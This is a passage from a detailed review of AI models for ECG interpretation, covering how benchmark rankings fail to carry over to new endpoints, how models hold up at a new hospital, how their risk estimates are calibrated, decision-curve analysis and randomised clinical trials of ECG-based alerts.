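| HuBERT-ECG | 0.908 | 0.956 | 0.792 | 0.719 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| KED | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.768 |
| ST-MEM | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.784 |
| S4, from scratch | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.819 | 0.780 | 0.714 | 0.793 |

S4's scores on the hospital tasks are well below those in Al-Masud and colleagues' comparison with earlier work (0.780 against 0.908 for heart diagnoses), probably because the two comparisons average over different lists of labels. The gaps between models within the table are still informative.

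ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC lead on adult ECG interpretation. ECGFounder is the best example of a ranking that fails to carry over. It has the highest score on SUPER but a median rank of sixth out of ten on both kinds of discharge diagnosis. Al-Masud and colleagues suggest that the diagnostic statements ECGFounder learned to predict in pretraining overlap little with the discharge codes. ECG-CPC was pretrained on the same 10.7 million ECGs without labels. It scores almost the same as ECGFounder on SUPER, but leads it by 0.013 on heart diagnoses, 0.018 on other diagnoses and 0.014 on EchoNext-Mini.

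ECG-CPC has only 3.8 million parameters and took three weeks to pretrain on a single graphics card. By Al-Masud and colleagues' median ranks, it is first or tied for first in five of the seven categories. It is alone in first place for heart structure and patient characteristics. It ties with S4 on heart diagnoses, with ECG-FM on other diagnoses, and with four foundation models and S4 on acute care. Al-Masud and colleagues report that it dominated all five categories, which somewhat overstates its lead.

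Outside ECG interpretation, pretraining often gained little or nothing over S4:

- On EchoNext-Mini, only ECG-CPC beat S4 significantly, by 0.012.
- On heart diagnoses, no foundation model did.
- On other diagnoses, ECG-CPC and ECG-FM did, by 0.005.
- On acute care, Al-Masud and colleagues write that none did, although their ranked list puts three models ahead of S4 on admission to intensive care, by 0.008 at most.

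The model with the best average score can also be the wrong choice for a particular clinic. ECG-CPC scored highest for a low ejection fraction (0.910), but S4 scored highest for a narrowed aortic valve, with 0.857 against 0.849 for ECG-CPC and 0.821 for ECGFounder. The test set has only 286 patients with a narrowed valve, so the gap between S4 and ECG-CPC may be noise.

The ranking of models can also change with the number of labelled ECGs, even for a single endpoint. Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned three foundation models on smaller and smaller samples of EchoNext-Mini. ECG-JEPA did best with fewer than about 1,000 training ECGs, and ECG-CPC with more. Between 250 and 1,000 ECGs, ECG-JEPA needed only 11% to 42% as many labels as S4 to reach the same score. A hospital with few labels therefore has a much stronger reason to use a foundation model than the full-data results suggest.

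### Is ECG-CPC's lead real?

Al-Masud and colleagues built ECG-CPC and also chose the tasks and the training settings. This is a concern even if they acted in good faith, because a team knows how to get the best out of its own model.

A second team, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), has since retested seven of the eight models in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, using 29 benchmarks, all 12 leads and the original fine-tuning protocol. ECG-CPC came first on 13 benchmarks, ECGFounder on eight, ECG-JEPA on four, HuBERT-ECG on two, and ST-MEM and MERL on one each. Coppola and colleagues were promoting a competing model, so they had no motive to favor ECG-CPC. But they reused most of the original tasks, so their result confirms the original measurements more than the choice of tasks.

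Coppola and colleagues also found that the gaps between the top models are small. On half of the 24 classification benchmarks, the best and third-best models were within 1.1 points of each other (AUROC × 100). On 13, at least one other model was statistically tied with the best.

ECG-CPC also leads only when it is fine-tuned or given a flexible final layer. With a linear final layer, it scored 0.800 on EchoNext-Mini, behind ST-MEM (0.816) and ECG-JEPA (0.806).

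### How well do eight models keep their order?

The published scores of Al-Masud and colleagues allow the same rank calculation as before, now with eight foundation models.

| Endpoint | Correlation with PTB-XL SUPER | Correlation with CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram findings (EchoNext-Mini) | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Heart diagnoses at discharge | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Other diagnoses at discharge | 0.44 | 0.40 |
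| Deterioration | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Death | 0.67 | 0.52 |

All twelve correlations are positive, so the standard benchmarks carry some information about the other endpoints. None reaches 0.74, roughly the value needed for significance at the 5% level with eight models. The ranking on CPSC2018 barely predicts the ranking on EchoNext-Mini. ECG-FM drops from second on CPSC2018 to last on EchoNext-Mini, while MERL rises from seventh to second.

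SUPER and CPSC2018 both use labels that experts read from the trace, yet the correlation between them is only 0.40, lower than SUPER's correlation with death or with echocardiogram findings. The source of the labels therefore can't be the only reason that rankings change. Differences in patients, recording machines and the number of rare labels probably matter too, as does noise, because many of these models are nearly tied.

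One set of results in the study looks wrong. HuBERT-ECG's fine-tuned scores match its linear-probe scores to three decimal places on all 11 MIMIC-IV tasks. Either fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged or the same figures went into both tables by mistake. With a frozen encoder and the more flexible final layer, HuBERT-ECG scored 0.736 on heart diagnoses, better than its reported fine-tuned score of 0.719. Its last place on the hospital tasks is therefore weak evidence that it performs poorly on them.

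### What an encoder can learn from a report

One explanation for the changes in ranking is that many encoders learned from ECG reports, which mention only what their writers look for in a trace. Lewis and colleagues make this argument in terms of information, saying that contrastive training rewards the encoder for keeping what the ECG and its text have in common, but not for keeping anything else.

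The usual training loss shows how this works. For ECG number i in a batch, it is:

loss = −ln( e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(i,j) )

Here s(i,j) is the similarity between the embeddings of ECG i and report j, and the sum runs over all reports in the batch. The loss falls when an ECG is more similar to its own report than to the others.

Suppose the machine wrote "sinus rhythm, normal ECG" for both patients in a batch of two, although the first patient's heart pumps weakly. The two reports have the same embedding, so s(1,1) equals s(1,2), the fraction is one half, and the loss is 0.69. Nothing the encoder extracts from the signal can change that loss, including any faint sign of weak pumping in the first trace. If the texts were instead discharge notes, one about heart failure and the other about a panic attack, the encoder could get the loss below 0.69, but only by finding a difference between the two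 ECGs.

An encoder might miss structural disease for this reason, but it will not necessarily do so. Many patients with weak hearts also have a bundle branch block or another abnormality that reports do mention, and an encoder that learns to recognize these abnormalities will detect some structural disease.

### Pretraining on other clinical notes

Lewis and colleagues tested the idea by building MS-ECG-FM, an encoder that learns to match ECGs to five kinds of text: machine ECG reports, cardiologists' ECG reports, echocardiogram reports, chest X-ray reports and discharge summaries. They pretrained it on about 720,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV and compared it with published models by linear probing. The scores on EchoNext-Mini, as AUROC × 100, were:

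| Encoder | EchoNext-Mini |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1 |
| D-BETA | 76.6 |
| MERL | 78.3 |
| MELP | 78.4 |
| ECGFounder | 79.2 |
| MS-ECG-FM | 83.4 |

On EchoNext-Mini, D-BETA, the best of Berger's encoders on rhythm, scored only half a point above the untrained encoder. MS-ECG-FM scored 81.7 with 10% of the training labels, higher than any other model scored with all of them. The patients in EchoNext-Mini come from New York and the notes come from Boston, so MS-ECG-FM can't have gained by learning one hospital's practices.

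The extra notes account for less than half of the improvement. Lewis and colleagues also pretrained their encoder on machine ECG reports alone, the same kind of text that MERL used, and it scored 81.5. Of the 5.1 points between MERL and MS-ECG-FM, 3.2 come from other changes, including a different architecture, better text embeddings and not rescaling the voltages. The other four kinds of note add 1.9 points. This modest gain is probably real, because the version pretrained on machine reports alone was significantly worse than the best version on nine of the eleven echocardiogram findings.

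The most informative part of the study compares encoders that each learned from a single kind of note. They share an architecture and training recipe, so they differ mainly in the text they learned from. The averages below are means of the per-label scores, over five labels for arrhythmia and eleven for structural disease.

| Text used in pretraining | Arrhythmia | Structural disease |
|---|---|---|
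| None (untrained) | 85.5 | 76.1 |
| Machine ECG reports | 95.8 | 81.5 |
| Cardiologists' ECG reports | 97.0 | 81.1 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Discharge summaries | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| All five kinds | 96.9 | 83.4 |

The encoder trained on cardiologists' ECG reports is the best of the single-text encoders on arrhythmia and the worst on structural disease, so a benchmark made only of rhythm labels would rank it first. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a ranking on waveform labels can fail to carry over to disease. However, much of the arrhythmia gap comes from one label, sinus arrhythmia, which is usually a harmless change in heart rate with breathing. The cardiologist-report encoder scored 94.1 on it and the discharge-summary encoder 78.7. Across the other four arrhythmia labels, the gap is less than one point.

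Echocardiogram reports helped less than discharge summaries did, even though they should be the ideal text for learning about structural disease. Lewis and colleagues think this may be because they had only 81,000 echocardiogram reports, from 34,000 patients, and at least 331,000 of every other kind of text.

The team also tested diagnoses from hospital codes, such as high potassium. The score on these rose from 76.9 with machine reports to 80.5 with discharge summaries. These results are less convincing than those on EchoNext-Mini because the test patients, though not in the pretraining data, came from the same hospital, where staff write the summaries and assign the codes from the same records.

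### Separating the method from the data

Published models differ in architecture, training method and data, so comparing them can't show which of these made a model better at tasks outside ECG interpretation. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) pretrained five encoders without text or labels, using the same 11 million ECGs and the same small S4-based network, so that only the training method differed.

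- In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the model reads an ECG up to some point and has to pick out the true continuation from other stretches of the same recording.
- In JEPA, it predicts the embedding of hidden parts of the signal from the visible parts.
- In data2vec, it predicts what a slowly updated copy of itself computes at the hidden positions.
- In DinoSR and HuBERT++, it predicts which of a set of learned clusters each hidden part belongs to.

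CPC tended to lead on heart structure, outcomes and patient characteristics, with JEPA second and data2vec last in most categories. Al-Masud and Strodthoff suggest that predicting what comes next suits a signal that unfolds in time better than filling in arbitrary gaps does. When they kept the training method and changed the network, the S4-based network matched or beat a transformer and a convolutional network under all five methods. They conclude that architecture matters more than training method.

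An encoder pretrained on 753,000 ECGs from the Harvard-Emory database did about as well as one pretrained on 759,000 from MIMIC-IV. For most methods, more data helped up to 11 million ECGs, but the gains were most consistent on PTB-XL SUPER and mixed on other tasks. Measuring progress on SUPER alone would therefore make the benefit of more data look more consistent than it is.

The study also suggests why ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA still lead on adult ECG interpretation. ECGFounder was pretrained to predict diagnostic statements, which is nearly the same task. ECG-JEPA was pretrained on some of the test datasets, without their labels, because its pretraining data included Chapman, Ningbo and CODE-15%. Al-Masud and Strodthoff found that extra pretraining on the target dataset improved results on nearly all tasks, so this overlap is an advantage. It doesn't guarantee a high ranking, since HuBERT-ECG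 ranks low on PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and both parts of CSN even though its pretraining data included them.

This is a much fairer comparison of methods than the earlier benchmark, but it comes from the same laboratory, and its CPC model is nearly the same as ECG-CPC. No independent team has repeated the experiment yet.

### General strength

Some encoders are better than others at almost everything. MS-ECG-FM has the highest average over 98 labels (93.6, against 91.5 for ECGFounder) and the highest score on EchoNext-Mini. Among the six encoders that Lewis and colleagues compared, the ranking on CSN matches the ranking on EchoNext-Mini except that MERL and D-BETA swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.94. For Berger's six encoders, the correlation between the same two datasets was 0.37. The difference is largely due to the choice of models, because a group with a wide range of quality keeps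 its order on almost any benchmark, while a group of similar models does not.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff also found that encoders with a lower pretraining loss tended to make fewer errors on adult ECGs, children's ECGs and echocardiogram findings, which suggests that some encoders are stronger across tasks.

Weak encoders tend to be weak on every endpoint. CLOCS ranks last among Berger's six encoders on SUPER, EchoNext-Mini, lung artery pressure and heart failure, and data2vec trails on most tasks in the controlled study. A poor encoder may discard information that every task needs. Researchers can therefore use PTB-XL to rule out models that aren't worth testing on harder endpoints.

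Even this use has risks. KED is near the bottom in most categories of the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues but ties for first place on heart failure in the experiment by Berger and colleagues, so a low score may reflect how a team tested the model. ECG-FM's results are harder to explain this way because they all come from one study. It is fifth of the eight foundation models on SUPER and last by 0.020 on EchoNext-Mini, yet it has the highest score for predicting death.

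## From a good score to a benefit for patients

A hospital that picks the top-ranked model for its chosen endpoint is still several steps away from helping a patient. The model has to work on people outside the hospital that supplied its training data, and its probabilities have to be roughly accurate. Someone has to decide how high a probability justifies a test or treatment, doctors have to act on the result, and their action has to benefit the patient. Benchmark scores measure little of this. Validation studies cover the early steps, and randomised trials, several of them from 2025 and 2026, cover the later ones.

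### Moving to a new hospital

In a study published in September 2026, Otabor and colleagues took the EchoNext-Mini baseline model, trained on patients in New York, and ran it without retraining on 45,878 patients in Boston. Each patient had an echocardiogram within a year after an ECG, and the study used only the latest qualifying ECG from each. The team built the labels from echocardiogram records in MIMIC-IV, following the EchoNext rules as closely as those records allowed. They also ran the model on its New York test set and reproduced the published AUROCs to within 0.003, so a coding error probably doesn't explain the Boston results.

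| Finding | AUROC in New York | AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Weak right ventricle | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Weak left ventricle | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| High pressure in the lung arteries | 0.770 | 0.768 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| Thick left ventricle | 0.734 | 0.679 |

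The composite score fell by only 0.030, but this is more than twice the margin by which ECG-CPC, the best foundation model on EchoNext-Mini, beat a small network trained from scratch. How well a model generalizes to new patients can therefore matter more than its leaderboard rank.

The losses were uneven. The scores for five of the eleven separate findings stayed within 0.010 of their New York values, while the score for a narrowed aortic valve, one of the most treatable conditions on the list, fell by 0.076. The drop for a leaking pulmonary valve is less informative because the New York test set has only about 20 cases of it.

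Otabor and colleagues looked for flaws in their labels that might explain the two most important drops in score. Many echocardiogram records had no grade for the aortic valve, but leaving out those records only changed the score from 0.783 to 0.782. MIMIC-IV also lacks a measurement of the heart's posterior wall. When they ignored either wall in the New York data, the score for thickness changed by at most 0.014. The model did better on severe thickening than on mild, which helps explain why its score for this label is low everywhere, but not why it dropped in Boston.

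Pooling patients of different ages also raises the composite score. The AUROC was 0.790 overall, but 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 for those aged 80 or over. Structural disease was present in 32% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest, and the model receives age as an input. Part of its overall score therefore comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, which a doctor could do without an ECG.

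Karabayir and Akbilgic are more optimistic and argue that ECG models generalise well. They cite a model trained on more than a million ECGs at a hospital system in North Carolina and then tested in Memphis, where the hospital used a different company's ECG software. For detecting an ejection fraction below 40%, its AUROC was 0.90 in North Carolina and 0.92 in Memphis. But it fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. In both these results and the Boston ones, AUROC tends to hold steady for conditions that change the ECG strongly, such as a very weak left ventricle, and to fall more for conditions that change it less.

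Forecasts also seem to perform worse in external validation. *Prognostic Value of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiography for All-Cause Mortality*, a meta-analysis by Ahn, Jang and colleagues, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.843 for predicting death and 0.758 in external validation. Results varied widely between studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The largest recent review of work on waveform labels covers 108 studies (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*). Many of the arrhythmia studies that used public benchmark data reported accuracy above 95%, some close to 99%. Larger clinical studies reported lower figures, such as a mean F1 score of 0.887 for a model that reads rhythm and conduction.

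This comparison is rough because accuracy and F1 are different measures. If 5% of recordings show an arrhythmia, a model that calls every recording normal is 95% accurate. The review's assessment of study quality is better evidence that the benchmark figures are too high. Elhussain and colleagues judged 37 of the 108 studies at high risk of bias and only 12 at low or low-to-moderate risk. Common faults were not testing on outside data and an unclear separation between training and test patients.

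### Most models cannot be tested

Outsiders can check EchoNext-Mini because its developers released the weights, which is unusual. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Croon and colleagues tried to compare published models for low ejection fraction on the same patients. They identified 51 models but could obtain only four. They ran these on 1,203 patients in Amsterdam who had an ECG and a cardiac MRI scan, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93.

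A spread of 0.10 on the same patients is large, and it would be hard to detect from separate papers that each used data from a different hospital. Nobody outside the teams that built the other 47 models can tell where those models would fall in that range.

All four models did worse on patients with atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex, and they raised many false alarms for patients whose ejection fraction was near the cut-off. Bollmann and colleagues consider the first weakness less serious than it looks, because doctors usually order an echocardiogram for these patients anyway. This is reasonable, and it means a hospital should care most about performance on ECGs that look ordinary, which few papers report separately.

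Real hospitals also produce recordings that a model can't use. Bollmann and colleagues report a test of an FDA-cleared device for detecting low ejection fraction. Of 16,000 ECGs from four US health systems, 2,040 did not meet the device's input requirements. The device's sensitivity was 84.5% on the rest and 76.5% when the researchers took the unusable recordings into account. Benchmark datasets contain no such recordings because their developers removed them beforehand.

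### When a 40% risk means 5%

A model is well calibrated if, among patients it assigns a 40% risk, about 40% have the disease. Otabor and colleagues compared the average predicted risk in Boston with the share of patients who had each finding.

| Finding | Average predicted risk | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 44% | 47.2% |
| Thick left ventricle | 42% | 22.4% |
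| Weak left ventricle | 40% | 16.0% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 40% | 5.1% |
| Fluid around the heart | 39% | 0.6% |

The model's predictions are close to correct for the composite but far too high for the separate findings. A doctor who took them literally would think that the average patient had a 40% chance of a narrowed aortic valve, about eight times the true figure. The model made the same error on its own test set in New York (34% predicted, 5.3% actual), so the change of hospital isn't the cause. Otabor and colleagues found that the model's final layer has nearly the same starting value for every finding, although some findings are more than 60 times as common as others in the training data. The outputs look like those of a model trained as if each disease were present in half of all patients.

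The Brier score shows how serious this is. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the patient's actual status (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower is better. For a narrowed aortic valve, the model scored 0.215, while a formula that gave every patient the same 5.1% risk would score about 0.048. The model's Brier score was worse than that of the constant guess on all eleven findings, even though its AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.84.

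The repair is simple. If π is the share of training patients who had the disease, the corrected prediction is:

ln(corrected odds) = ln(released odds) + ln(π / (1 − π))

Suppose 5% of the training patients had the disease, so π / (1 − π) is 1/19. A released prediction of 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. Dividing by 19 gives odds of 0.035, or a risk of 3.4%. A released prediction of 80% has odds of 4, and the corrected risk is 17%. The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

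The correction needs no echocardiograms from the new hospital, because the training frequencies come with the public dataset. On the New York test set, it reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates across the twelve outputs from 0.251 to 0.014. In Boston, it reduced the gap for the narrowed aortic valve from 0.354 to 0.005.

The correction works less well where local frequencies differ from those in training. Fluid around the heart was about twice as common in New York as in Boston, and for this finding the corrected model was still slightly worse than a constant guess. The correction also moves every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it can't help when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, as they were for the thick left ventricle. A hospital with its own echocardiograms can fix both problems with Platt scaling, which fits a new intercept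 and slope to the model's log-odds.

Good calibration does not make up for weak detection. After either correction, the model's Brier score for a narrowed aortic valve was only about 5% better than that of the constant guess. Its predicted risks were then well calibrated, but for most patients they were close to the average.

### What a positive result means

Hospitals can't carry a positive predictive value over from a benchmark, because that value depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic uses a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 patients. The table compares the EchoNext-Mini test set, where 43% of patients have structural disease, with a population where 5% do.

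| Per 1,000 patients | 43% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 344 of 430 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 114 of 570 | 190 of 950 |
| Positive results that are right | 75% | 17% |
| Negative results that are right | 84% | 99% |

The model is identical in both columns, but in the second column five out of six alarms are false. That can still be acceptable, because a positive result raises the patient's estimated risk from 5% to 17% and an echocardiogram is painless. Whether the scan is worth doing depends on how many the clinic can provide. The FDA-cleared device falls between the two cases. Its positive results were right 30.5% of the time and its negative results 98.4% of the time, which implies that about 8% of the patients had a low ejection fraction.

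The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often don't. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of a Mayo Clinic model that detects an ejection fraction below 35%. Among 16,056 Mayo patients, 7.8% of whom had the condition, sensitivity was 82.5% and specificity was 86.8%. Among adults from two Russian cities, 0.6% of whom had it, sensitivity was 26.9% and specificity was 97.4%.

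In Russia, the model missed nearly three quarters of the cases, and only about 6% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC there was still 0.82, so it could rank the Russian patients fairly well. The cut-off from Mayo was probably too high for a population with fewer and milder cases. A lower cut-off would have found more cases but also raised more false alarms.

### Choosing when to act

Decision-curve analysis is a way to test whether acting on a model's output does more good than harm. It starts from the threshold probability t, the risk at which a doctor would be just willing to order a scan. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts nine unnecessary scans for every case found, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a case. For n patients, the net benefit is:

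net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The formula can be applied to the two populations above, with a threshold of 10%.

| Policy | 43% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the patients the model flags | 0.331 | 0.019 |
| Scan everyone | 0.367 | −0.056 |
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 |

At 5% prevalence, using the model is better than scanning everyone or nobody. At 43%, scanning everyone is better than using the model, because missing 86 sick patients is worse than scanning 570 healthy ones. A lower cut-off would improve the model's result at 43%, but its usefulness would still depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested.

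Otabor and colleagues ran this analysis for the composite label in Boston, where 47% of the patients had structural disease. Below a threshold of about 10%, the model offered no clear advantage over scanning everyone, but above it the model was better. The model would therefore help hospitals where scans are scarce enough that doctors want a fairly high chance of finding disease before ordering one, and would add little elsewhere.

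They also considered a hospital that could scan only 10% of the 45,878 patients. If it scanned those with the highest scores, 90.1% of the scans would find disease, and the hospital would find 19.1% of all cases, compared with 10% if it chose patients at random. To find half of all cases, it would have to scan 30% of the patients by score, or 50% at random. No ranking could have done much better in the top 10%, because 47% of the patients were ill. A perfect ranking would find 2.12 times as many cases as random selection, and the model found 1.91 times as many.

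These figures overstate the model's advantage, as Otabor and colleagues acknowledge, because hospitals don't scan patients in random order and doctors already put urgent cases first. Every patient in the data had received an echocardiogram, so the study can't show whether the model would find disease in people whose doctors had not thought of ordering one. The EchoNext team calls this a safety-net use, and testing it requires a prospective study.

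### Trials for low ejection fraction

Randomised trials are the best test of whether a model changes care, but few exist. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* lists 11 prospective trials of ECG models.

The best-known trial is EAGLE, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The trial randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 US clinics and hospitals. The 181 clinicians in one group saw a model's estimate of whether a patient's ejection fraction was low, while the 177 in the other gave usual care. Randomising whole teams reduces the risk that clinicians who learn from the model's estimates will also treat control patients differently. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and had an ECG as part of their normal care.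 The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

| | With the model | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnosis, patients the model flagged | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Echocardiogram, patients the model flagged | 49.6% | 38.1% |

With the model, more of the flagged patients had a scan, which led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. In both groups, nearly 40% of the flagged patients who had a scan had a low ejection fraction.

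Half of the flagged patients in the model group never had an echocardiogram. If they had the disease as often as those who were scanned, scanning all of them would have doubled the number of diagnoses among flagged patients. The real gain would probably be smaller, since doctors are likely to have scanned the patients they were most worried about. Even so, getting doctors to follow up alerts would probably have found more disease than replacing the model with one whose AUROC was 0.01 higher.

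*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. The trial randomised patients by medical record number. Within 30 days, 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% interval 1.11 to 2.03).

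Here, by contrast, the alerts helped doctors choose patients for echocardiograms better, without increasing the number ordered. Among flagged patients who had a scan, 34.2% in the alert group had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Flagged patients in the alert group also saw a cardiologist more often (29.3% against 23.5%), though Tsai and colleagues added this comparison after seeing the data. About the same share of each group died within 30 days (4.3% and 4.5%), but that is a short time for heart failure drugs to prevent deaths, so this result is weak evidence about long-term benefit.

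*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed et al., October 2026) combined these two trials with one in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening increased new diagnoses by 36% (95% interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The paper's text rates the certainty of this evidence as high, but its table rates it as low. The low rating is more convincing, because the doctors knew which patients had an AI result and the three trials used different follow-up periods. In the Nigerian trial, every woman in the AI group also had an echocardiogram at the start, and more scans lead to more diagnoses whether or not the model works.

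None of these trials shows that patients live longer or feel better because of the earlier diagnosis. Treatments for a weak heart work, so a benefit is plausible, but some of the extra cases may be mild. Current trials will not answer this question either. HEART-AI, which Abbaoui and colleagues describe, tests whether a modified EchoNext model doubles the rate of diagnosis of structural heart disease within 90 days. Mayo Clinic's registered trial, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, also measures diagnoses, in its case of an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

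### A trial that counted deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that predicts death. They randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. The physician received a warning when a patient in the intervention group had a risk score above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of emergency department and ward patients exceeded that threshold, because they were sicker than the reference population.

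Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the difference came from patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. This was the only randomised trial in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* to report a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

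The result is important but fragile. Its confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That is a far larger effect than most heart treatments achieve, and it probably rests on only about 20 deaths. Lin and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the alerts reduced mortality, although flagged patients did receive more intensive care. In the control group, the score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so it measures general severity of illness as well as heart disease.

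The trial compared an alert with no alert. The model's score was correlated with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score that nurses calculate from vital signs. An alert based on those measures alone might have saved some of the same patients, but the trial didn't test one. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

### A large trial with no overall effect

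TRICORDER, the largest of the recent trials, randomised 205 UK general practices to test a stethoscope that also records a single-lead ECG and runs algorithms for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). The stethoscopes and training went to 96 practices with 701,933 patients, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients continued as usual (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

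After 12 months, the practices with AI-enabled stethoscopes had diagnosed no more heart failure than the control practices. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases in the practices with stethoscopes and 1,984 in the control practices. The raw rates were 1.9 and 2.3 cases per 1,000 patients, respectively.

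Doctors hardly used the stethoscopes, carrying out nearly 13,000 examinations, fewer than one for every 50 registered patients. Patients who had been examined had much higher detection rates than similar patients in the control practices, including 1.92 times as many diagnoses of valve disease. But as StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out, this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors presumably used the stethoscope when they already suspected a problem, and those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway.

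A trial of screening for atrial fibrillation in England, described in the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, had the same problem. An algorithm selected high-risk patients for testing at six practices. Doctors diagnosed an arrhythmia in 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, which is not a clear difference. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. In both trials, the overall result depended on how many people used the tool, which no benchmark measures.

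### Heart attacks and the value of reading the trace

The ARISE trial tested a model on a finding that cardiologists can see, the ECG pattern of a heart attack with a raised ST segment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023), the trial randomised 43,994 patients, and those in the AI group reached the catheter laboratory 43.3 minutes after the ECG, compared with 52.3 minutes in the control group. Kim and colleagues report that the time from hospital arrival to the opening of the artery was 82 minutes with the model and 96 without. About 89% of the alerts were correct.

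Most of the 43,994 patients had no heart attack. The analysis of treatment times covers 77 patients in the AI group and 68 in the control group. Kim and colleagues also point out that the trial took place at one centre and that the analysis did not keep all patients in their randomly assigned groups, which may have favoured the model.

Kim and colleagues also report 27% lower odds of cardiac death in the AI group. They suggest that faster treatment contributed, but it is unlikely to explain much of the difference. By their own estimate, a 30-minute delay raises one-year mortality by 7.5%, so saving 14 minutes would lower it by only 3% or 4%. Ejection fractions and lengths of stay were also similar in the two groups. The time saving is well supported, but a larger trial is needed to confirm the reduction in deaths.

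The model was useful because it was fast and always available, not because it found anything hidden in the ECG. Kim and colleagues describe a related system for ambulances that responded to an ECG in 37 seconds on average, while physicians averaged 113 seconds and sometimes took almost ten minutes.

Faster treatment may not benefit patients overall if the model raises too many false alarms. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a 2024 study of 1,524 patients in Busan, South Korea, in which doctors saw the model's output on alternate days. The model caught 96.7% of heart attacks with a raised ST segment, compared with 68.3% for doctors working alone, but its specificity was 75.9%, compared with 84.5% for the doctors. Patients received treatment sooner on the days with AI, though the study was not randomised. A hospital would have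 to weigh the time saved against preparing more patients for a procedure they don't need.

Taken together, the trials give no reason to prefer one source of labels over the others.

| Trial | What the model looks for | Can a reader see it in the trace? | Main result (model against usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARISE | heart attack with raised ST segment | yes | artery open after 82 minutes against 96 |
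| EAGLE | low ejection fraction | not reliably | 2.1% newly diagnosed against 1.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues | low ejection fraction | not reliably | 1.5% newly diagnosed against 1.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | high risk of death | no | 3.6% died against 4.3% |

Three of the four results come from connected teams in Taiwan, so the evidence is less independent than it looks in the table. The cardiologist Chin-Sheng Lin presented ARISE, led the trial that counted deaths and is an author of the trial by Tsai and colleagues. Other hospitals need to replicate these results.

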